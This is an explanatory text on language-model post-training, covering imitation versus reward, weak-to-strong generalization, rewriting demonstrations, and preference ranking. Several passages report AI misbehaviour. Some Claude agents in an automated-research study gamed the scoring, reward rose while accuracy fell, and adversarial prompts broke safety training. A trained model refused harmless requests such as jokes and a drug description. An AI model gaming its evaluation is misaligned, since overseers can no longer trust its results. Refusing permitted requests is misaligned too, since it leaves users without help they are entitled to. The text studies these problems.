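Training on rewards can go wrong without anyone noticing, because the reward that developers watch keeps improving. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. In another run, the entropy of a model that searched for information collapsed at step 30. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. When it collapses, the model gives nearly the same response every time, which leaves reinforcement learning few different responses to choose from. Verma ran these experiments on one or a few graphics processors and wrote the book around failures, so the examples show that such failures can happen but not how often.

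Behavior cloning protects variety better than training on a reward does, because its loss heavily penalizes a model for ruling out anything that people do. A reward includes no such penalty unless developers add one. The penalty also preserves people's mistakes, which is why Christiano's robot kept knocking over the blocks.

Goldberg's warning about answers that a model never gives also applies to correct answers. If every attempt scores zero, the model learns nothing from the rewards. Verma recommends beginning with SFT, and so treats copying human answers as a first step that rewards cannot easily replace.

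### Strong students of weak teachers

If a model can already write better than its annotators, training on their answers may limit it. The *Llama 2* report (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) says that answers sampled from Meta's fine-tuned model were often competitive with those annotators wrote by hand. Meta therefore moved much of its annotation work from writing answers to comparing them.

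In the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model explores, so they trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. They therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning. Their result makes a strong case against demonstrations where a program can check the answer, but a weaker one where the answer has to be readable or there is nothing to check it against.

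Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied directly what happens when a teacher is weaker than its student. The group, which included Leo Gao, first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This teacher labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trained on its labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They called that result the ceiling and measured how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student recovered:

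$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost nothing when the teacher was very small. They did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where they usually recovered about 10%. This result is the least encouraging because developers train assistants on such predictions.

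This is probably because the student already has much of the ability the task requires, and the labels mostly indicate which task to do. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data it should copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. When the teacher was much smaller, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

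The most effective fix on the language tasks was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. The students in these experiments did better than their teachers largely because they copied them imperfectly, which makes the results weak support for copying.

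Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their student models had read human work on similar tasks during pretraining, whereas a future model may have no examples of better-than-human work to draw on. A future model may also imitate people more easily than these students imitated a small model. Most of the labels were choices between two options, while a written answer gives the student much more to copy, including the writer's style, knowledge and confidence.

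Later theoretical work also suggests that a student can copy its teacher too closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for the student's success: greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, and stopping early. The last two keep the student from fitting every label.

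Other researchers try to remove the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, so that the student can train on those alone. The method also matters when a model is given a new kind of question. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) took models that predict people's preferences and tested them on a kind of data they had not trained on. Training on a weak teacher's labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 1.15 points with the plain method and by 0.23 points with the best one.

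Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a larger improvement. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then spent five days inventing and testing methods and recovered 97%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains some of the new methods. In one, the student estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines the teacher's label with its own opinion. In another, the student keeps only the half of the labels that best fit its own way of grouping the examples. Unlike behavior cloning, both methods use the teacher's answer as evidence about the truth rather than assuming it is correct.

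The best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. However, one of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Some of the agents also exploited the scoring. One stopped using the teacher because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but such behavior makes copying human answers look attractive.

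### When a copy outplays the people it copied

A model with a weak teacher can draw on its own pretraining. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) argues that even a model that has learned only from its demonstrators can outperform all of them, provided they make different mistakes.

Suppose $k$ experts answer the same questions, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A model that copies all of them equally learns the average of these probabilities, $\bar f$. If $R$ is the average score of someone's answers, then the score of a model that samples from $\bar f$ is the average of the experts' scores:

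$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that perfectly copies a group of experts matches their average performance, so it can't beat the best of them. This limit doesn't apply if the model gives the most probable answer instead of sampling one. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

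For example, suppose every question has seven possible answers, and each expert picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A model that samples is right 40% of the time, like the experts. A model that always picks the most probable answer is always right. But if the experts make the same wrong choice the other 60% of the time, that answer is the most probable one, and the second model is always wrong.

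Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three small models on the moves and results of human chess games from Lichess, without giving them the rules. The first model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players.

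Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. A vote should have this effect, because a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors this way does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

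The third model played no better than the best players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the moves of players rated up to 1500 varied less, which they confirmed for common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes them. If they are right, the method will help least with the best demonstrators, because their remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

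Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways to overcome shared errors. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert some true and some false beliefs, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature.

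People often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can give the wrong answer. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because the few who understand a subject then produce much of the text about it. With enough such experts, the model became nearly perfect even when each knew just 1% of the facts. This fits LIMA's forum answers, where people chose which questions to answer, better than it fits paid annotators who have to answer whatever question they receive.

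Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer because they required facts from two experts. The model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It got over 60% right when it wrote down the intermediate fact first. A model trained to copy people can therefore combine their knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer alone, though in this test it did so much less reliably than it recalled single facts.

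None of this closes a knowledge gap between the writers and the model, which is why always choosing the most probable reply helped so little in the earlier example with four possible answers. A vote can cancel mistakes that differ from one writer to the next, but it can't supply a fact the writers had and the model lacks. The proof in *Transcendence* doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the experts answer from the same information the model is given.

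## The case for rewriting demonstrations to fit the model

If an answer depends on something its writer knew and the model doesn't, someone can rewrite the answer before the model trains on it. The model still learns by imitation, but from a demonstration it could have written. Christiano proposed that the demonstrator adapt the demonstration. More recent methods let people write as they like and have a language model adapt their answers.

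### Meeting halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game between a human called Hugh and two AIs called Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur each perform the same task, and Eva guesses which result came from which player. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task. Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh and knows nothing about the task.

Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Since Hugh never fails, a failed attempt always tells Eva that it was Arthur's, so Arthur can fool her only by succeeding in a way that Hugh might have. In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon learn that a pile finished in three seconds is Hugh's work. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur, the robot, would have a successful performance to copy.

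Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example of what happens when the human doesn't adapt. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained to fool Eva may then chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. Christiano proposes that the human find out what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars.

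The game can teach Arthur only what lies in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. This can be small, because two players may both be able to do something but share no way of doing it. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but moving is outside the intersection. More generally, suppose Eva sorts every way of doing a task into human ways and AI ways. The task is outside the intersection if she can learn to sort them so that Hugh can't succeed in any AI way and Arthur can't succeed in any human way, and inside it otherwise.

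Christiano accepts this limit because the game seems safe. Only Hugh is trying to achieve anything in the world, and he is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic way of doing it. The harder, practical problem is that Hugh has to understand what gives him away and may need help from other AI systems to hide it. Someone writing answers for a language model would have to leave out whatever the model doesn't know without being able to see what that is, whereas a program can test the model to find out.

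### Removing facts the model doesn't know

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods of fitting the facts in a demonstration to the model. Three of them break an answer into claims, statements that can each be checked separately. A claim is known if the base model reliably learned it in pretraining, and unknown otherwise. Whether a claim is known is separate from whether it is true, because a model may have learned something false or failed to learn something true. Opinions and simple inferences from the prompt require no stored knowledge, so Becker and colleagues always keep them.

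Nobody can read a list of facts out of a model, so each method has to estimate what the model knows.

FLAME, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the human answer when a prompt calls for factual knowledge. A classifier identifies these prompts, and the base model writes new answers to them after reading a few similar questions with their answers. FLAME keeps the human answers to other prompts, such as requests to summarize a text. The method assumes that a model writes what it knows, but a base model also makes things up, and when it does, FLAME trains the model on those false claims.

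Evidence Rewrite, one of Becker and colleagues' two new methods, adds a fact check to FLAME. The base model drafts an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the result into claims, compares each with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the claims the passages support. If too little is left to answer the question, it writes a refusal.

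UNIT_cut, a method from 2025, splits the human answer into claims, measures the probability the base model assigns to each one in context, and deletes those below a threshold. This takes little compute, but the probability depends partly on how the human phrased the claim and where it came in the answer.

Recall Rewrite, the other new method, also starts from the human answer but questions the base model about each claim. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, writes five questions about the claim that make sense without the original prompt. The base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. If $e_j$ of the two answers to question $j$ imply the claim and $d_j$ contradict it, the claim counts as known when both of these conditions hold:

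$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that implies it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. Requiring two supporting answers guards against a question that gives the answer away. Tolerating two contradictions allows for vague questions that have several correct answers. GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims from the human answer, keeping its structure and style where possible, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

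### One answer, claim by claim

One person in Becker and colleagues' data asked what the capital of Poland was in 1640. The human answer named Warsaw, added that it had become the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and explained that it lay midway between Kraków and Vilnius. GPT-5 mini's list of claims included these three:

| Claim | Answers that imply it | Answers that contradict it | Unrelated answers | Result |
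|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw was Poland's capital in 1640 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Kept |
| Warsaw became the Commonwealth's capital in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| The capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Kept |

The claim that Warsaw was the capital in 1640 passes easily, because two contradicting answers can come from at most two questions, and the rule allows that many.

The claim that Warsaw became the capital in 1596 fails even though seven of the ten answers imply it. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine answers gave the right year, but three of the ten named Lwów, Kraków or Lublin as the city. Those three answers came from three different questions, one more than the rule allows.

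The claim about the move from Kraków means nearly the same thing, and only four answers implied it. It passed because its questions mentioned Kraków as the old capital and no answer contradicted it. The rewriter then deleted the sentence about 1596 and left the rest of the human's answer unchanged, so the model lost a fact it had mostly learned.

The method worked better on a question about dark matter. The human had written that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of total mass and energy. The rewriter removed the figure and kept the definition. The human's figure was correct, but training on it would have taught the model to state a number it did not recall.

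Most answers changed little. The base model had learned 79% of the claims that required knowledge, and the typical rewritten answer was 97% as long as the original. The rewriter processed 3,467 answers and replaced 302 of them with refusals.

### Fewer errors and fewer answers

To compare the methods, Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the opening exchanges of 3,468 conversations from OASST1, a volunteer-written collection. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore, the average share of an answer's claims that a source supports, with refusals counted as fully supported.

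| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (plain SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT_cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME did no better than the human answers, so having the base model write the facts is not enough by itself. Recall Rewrite more than doubled the score, but the model also gave half as many correct facts and refused half the questions. Those 252 refusals account for 50 of its 76 points.

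A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whose biographies both the plain model and the Recall Rewrite model wrote. For these people, the plain model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%, but more than half of the table's rise from 36% to 56% came from the Recall Rewrite model skipping people whom the plain model mostly got wrong.

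The Recall Rewrite model mostly refused questions that the plain model answered badly. The plain model answered 248 of the 252 refused questions, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, for instance, the plain model described an invented Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Recall Rewrite can place refusals more accurately than annotators can because it tests the model first.

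However, the results depend heavily on the number of refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues included only 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies and its FActScore fell to 49.7. Of the claims it made, 43.9% were supported, slightly less than for the UNIT_cut model. So on biographies, much of Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT_cut comes from teaching the model to refuse. Removing unknown claims still seems to help, since another test that varied only the share of known claims also found better results with answers the model knew.

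The differences were smaller on WildHalu, a test covering 500 people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Recall Rewrite raised FActScore from 74.4 to 84.1, with 55 refusals. In one case, the plain model described Monocle3, a program for analyzing gene activity in single cells, as a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model described it correctly. The base model evidently contained some information about the program that plain SFT had not trained it to use.

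The feedback stage that follows SFT might make rewriting unnecessary. Becker and colleagues studied this using OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. After SFT came DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then RLVR, which is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Refused biographies | Supported claims in biographies | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, WildHalu |
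|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 34.7 | 75.6 |
| Developers' DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| Developers' RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 72.4 | 78.4 |
| Plain SFT on OASST1 | 3 | 5,347 | 35.2 | 75.8 |
| Recall Rewrite on OASST1 | 120 | 3,730 | 56.6 | 82.5 |

Recall Rewrite did best on WildHalu, using only a few thousand examples and no feedback. On biographies it did much worse than both feedback stages. Feedback also taught the model to refuse without reducing the number of correct facts it gave, whereas Recall Rewrite cut that number by 30%. The comparison is rough because the developers used different training data, and Becker and colleagues did not test whether rewriting and feedback together help more than either alone.

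### Restating answers in the model's own words

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) blame the difference between the training text and what the model would write itself. Their solution is to keep the content of each answer and change the wording.

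They show the model a question with its original answer $y$ and ask it to write its own response, using that answer as a guide. Call the result $\tilde{y}$. Where the question has a definite solution, as in mathematics, a program compares the two and selects the text to train on:

$$y' = \begin{cases} \tilde{y} & \text{if } \tilde{y} \text{ and } y \text{ reach the same final answer} \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

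The model then trains on $y'$ with ordinary SFT, with only the question as input. Yang and colleagues call this self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues later used the same abbreviation for another method.

Most of the tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, a small assistant from Meta. Plain SFT on examples of calling software tools raised the model's tool-calling accuracy from 19.6% to 34.8%, but lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%. SFT on restated answers raised tool-calling accuracy to 36.6% and left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged at 29.1%.

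Restating the answers also preserved some of the model's safety training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems and then gave it harmful requests with extra text designed to trick it into complying. The share of safe responses fell from 89% to 55% after training on the original answers and to 66% after training on restated ones. Even LIMA's 1,000 examples, which had turned a base model into a good assistant, made this model's answers worse. Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time. That fell to 41% after training on LIMA's original answers and to 59% after training on restated ones.

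Rewriting doesn't help with facts the model doesn't know. A model that sees the title *Solo* in the original answer can copy it into its rewrite, and it will then train on a title it still doesn't know.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, show the model an expert's solution only when its own attempts fail. The model first tries each mathematics problem ten times without help. If any attempt is correct, one correct attempt becomes the training example. If all ten fail, the model reads the expert's solution and makes ten more attempts to solve the problem in its own way. If those attempts fail too, the expert's solution goes into the training data unchanged.

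Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 60% of about 48,000 problems without help, so for most problems the demonstration was used only to check the model's answer. It solved another 24% after reading the solution, and the remaining 16% kept their original demonstrations. Training on this mixture gave an average accuracy of 30.3% over five mathematics tests, compared with 23.2% for plain SFT and 21.7% for no training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general assistant, fell from 15.4% to 11.4% with plain SFT but rose to 19.1% with the mixture.

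Changing the loss helped more than changing the data. Dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens that have low probability under the model, brought the two models to 36.6% and 22.5% without any rewriting. Adding the rewritten data raised these figures to 42.0% and 24.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how likely Qwen was to write each solution unaided, using log-probability, where a value closer to zero means more likely. The solutions Qwen found by itself averaged −83, against −184 for the expert's solutions to the same problems. On the harder problems, where Qwen had to read the expert's solution first and put it in its own words, the average improved only slightly, from −281 for the expert's solutions to −259 for Qwen's versions.

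### Training a rewriter

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that a model writes differently after reading a solution than after reading only the question. In training, the model sees only the question, so a restatement that was natural when it was rewriting the solution can still be unnatural as an answer.

They used reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter, a copy of the model with a small set of adjustable numbers added. For each question the rewriter produces ten versions of the expert's answer, and each version earns this reward:

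$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\bigr)$$

The term $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if a program confirms the final answer and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the reasoning sound. Otherwise it is 0, and the version gets no reward. The term $r_{\text{dist}}$ is larger for versions that the original model would be more likely to write after reading only the question. The term $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards a version for differing from the other acceptable ones, because a fixed rewriting prompt tends to produce similar text. The two $\lambda$ values weight these terms. Once trained, the rewriter produces one version of each answer, and the expert's text stays if that version fails the check.

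Wang and colleagues compared this with the earlier methods by training models on mathematics and testing them on both mathematics and general knowledge. These are the average scores for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

| Training answers | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Original answers (plain SFT) | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Restated answers | 19.8 | 40.3 |
| Solved alone first, then with help | 20.3 | 40.4 |
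| Trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 |

Both earlier methods taught this model less mathematics than plain SFT did, though their inventors had found the opposite with other models and data. With the trained rewriter, the model lost little of SFT's gain in mathematics and avoided about three quarters of the forgetting. Removing the reward for natural answers lowered the general score to 39.4, which supports the explanation. Reinforcement learning on the model itself, without demonstrations, preserved the general score equally well but raised the mathematics score only to 19.8.

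Wang and colleagues found that a rewriter trained on mathematics also worked on answers to medical exam questions. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers scored 63.9 on the medical test, close to plain SFT's 64.8, while its general score fell by 4% instead of 21%.

### Keeping only the steps a model can follow

A solution can also be too hard for a model to follow. *Beyond Templates* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for small models that keeps the start of an expert's solution and lets the model write the rest. After each of the expert's steps, the model tries several times to finish the problem, and the researchers record how often it gets the right answer. This success rate usually rises over the first few steps and then drops sharply, presumably because the expert has begun something the model can't continue. The researchers cut the solution at the drop, have the model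 complete it, and discard the example if the model doesn't reach the expert's final answer.

LIMO is a set of 817 carefully selected mathematics solutions. A model with half a billion parameters ended up with 202 usable examples from it, and a model with three billion ended up with 621. These counts roughly show how Christiano's intersection grows as the learner becomes more capable.

Most of the method's benefit came from avoiding the harm done by plain SFT. Wu and colleagues also used 5,383 long solutions written by a much larger model. Plain SFT on these lowered the three-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.4 to 43.7, while SFT on the adapted solutions raised it to 51.5. The gain over the original model was larger on LIMO, at nearly four points.

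### What goes wrong in a rewrite

A rewrite can change the meaning of the original. In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model restate expert solutions during reinforcement learning and gave each restatement the expert solution's reward without checking it. The restatements often drifted from the expert's meaning, especially in problems with many steps, so the model earned full reward for faulty reasoning. The method brought no improvement. This is weak evidence against rewriting in general, since the methods above were used for SFT and usually check the final answer, but it shows why that check is needed.

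Such checks are much harder outside mathematics and programming, where there is often no final answer to compare. They can also miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Wang and colleagues' second check is meant to catch this, but they have not compared its results with human judgments.

Removing claims can also damage an answer. In the OASST1 data, one user typed a line from the song "What Is Love". The human-written answer gave the song's title, year and singer, and asked whether the user wanted to know more about it. The rewriter deleted those three details but still asked whether the user wanted to know more about "the song". In an answer about the programming language Rust, the rewriter removed a claim about one feature of the language by rewriting the code without that feature.

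The probing questions also don't always measure what the model knows. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 1,575 had no contradicting answer. One was that a large language model processes and generates human language. Most of the base model's answers described "language models" without the word "large", and GPT-5 mini judged them unrelated.

The rewriter also refused too readily. One user wrote that all pizzas are food, said they had eaten no food that day, and asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The human correctly answered no. The rewriter removed no claims from this answer but still replaced it with a statement that it had insufficient information. It refused in this way, without removing any claims, for seven answers. In 114 of its 302 refusals, it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge. More than half of those 114 answers contained code.

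The trained model picked up this habit. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems, which require little or no factual knowledge. It also refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 claims the plain model had made about it were correct. On questions about invented concepts, it refused 66% of those it should have refused, up from 44% for the plain model, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to refuse when it has removed nothing, but this would fix only the clearest cases.

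Cost matters less for small datasets. Rewriting the whole collection with Recall Rewrite cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per answer. At that rate a million answers would cost nearly $13,000, and developers would have to repeat the probing for each new base model because models differ in what they have learned. Becker and colleagues think large datasets will need a cheaper way to estimate what a model has learned. Training Wang and colleagues' rewriter took 38 hours on one graphics processor, compared with six for the fine-tuning itself, though developers can reuse the rewriter for other subjects with the same model.

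Rewriting with another model can also add that model's preferences to the data. In Recall Rewrite, this could happen at every step, because GPT-5 mini decides which claims need checking, writes the questions, judges the replies and chooses the final wording. Becker and colleagues recommend trying several rewriting models and having people inspect the results. Having a model rewrite the answers it will be trained on avoids this outside influence, but it can reinforce the model's own habits and mistakes.

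Even a perfect version of Recall Rewrite would remove true and useful facts that the model doesn't already know, such as the 85% figure for dark matter. Becker and colleagues accept this loss. They consider SFT a poor way to teach facts, since a model usually needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably. They recommend further pretraining or letting the model look things up instead.

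## The case for ranking answers instead of writing them

Rewriting an answer to fit a model requires someone to find out what the model knows. Ranking avoids that step because the model writes the answers and people only judge them. Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and people judge only answers that the model can actually give. For example, a judge watching Christiano's block-stacking robot would prefer a slow stack to a collapsed pile, even though no demonstration showed slow stacking.

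Goldberg gives two more reasons. The first is that copying penalizes equally good answers that are worded differently, though he doubts that this matters much. He finds the second, negative feedback, more persuasive. Demonstrations show only what is right, so a careless teacher can leave out the one example that would have corrected a wrong idea. A model that produces its own answers can test the idea, and an honest teacher has to reject it. The drawback is a weaker signal, because a judgment of a whole answer does not indicate which words were good or bad, whereas a demonstration supplies a target for every token.

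### From comparisons to a score

Most methods rely on a model of comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and the gap between two scores determines how often judges prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

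Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Judges split evenly between answers with equal scores. They prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. For each pair in which a judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is:

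$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

If the reward model scores the judge's choice 2 points higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the judge's choice 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. If 70% of judges prefer one answer and 30% the other, the average loss is lowest when the majority's choice scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

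The finished reward model can score any number of new answers without a human. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model's policy $\pi$ toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. For each prompt, training tries to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

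$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this equation to do without a reward model. Solving it for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores:

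$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, the loss with $\beta$ = 0.1 falls to 0.63. This training needs only a fixed collection of answer pairs, and the model does not have to write new answers.

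### When "I don't know" earns the most

In the earlier example, a model gave four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a perfect copy of the annotators was wrong 63% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0, the perfect copy averages 0.27 − 0.63 = −0.36 points. Always giving the most probable answer averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Saying "I don't know" scores higher than both, and a model can learn this without anyone else knowing what it knows. Gao argues in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that this kind of training pushes a model toward the right level of confidence, because it loses reward when it is consistently too confident or too hesitant.

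The result depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer earns $R$, a wrong one loses $W$ and "I don't know" earns $A$, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer when:

$$pR - (1-p)W > A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{A + W}{R + W}$$

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Best guess earns | Better reply | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | "I don't know" | 50% |
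| +1 | −3 | 0 | −1.4 | "I don't know" | 75% |
| +1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | Guess | 33% |
| +3 | −1 | 0 | +0.6 | Guess | 25% |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Guess | 25% |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | Guess | 0% |

Goldberg suggests very high scores for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, but warns that this is hard to get right. One reason, shown in the table, is that raising the reward for correct answers makes guessing more attractive unless the penalty for errors rises too.

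Comparisons add a complication because judges never state how much worse an error is than no answer. The reward model infers the gaps in reward from how consistently judges choose. Suppose they prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 62% of the time. The gaps are then about 2 and 0.5 points. If the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, guessing averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 points more than "I don't know". The model therefore learns to guess, even though a majority of judges chose correctly in both comparisons.

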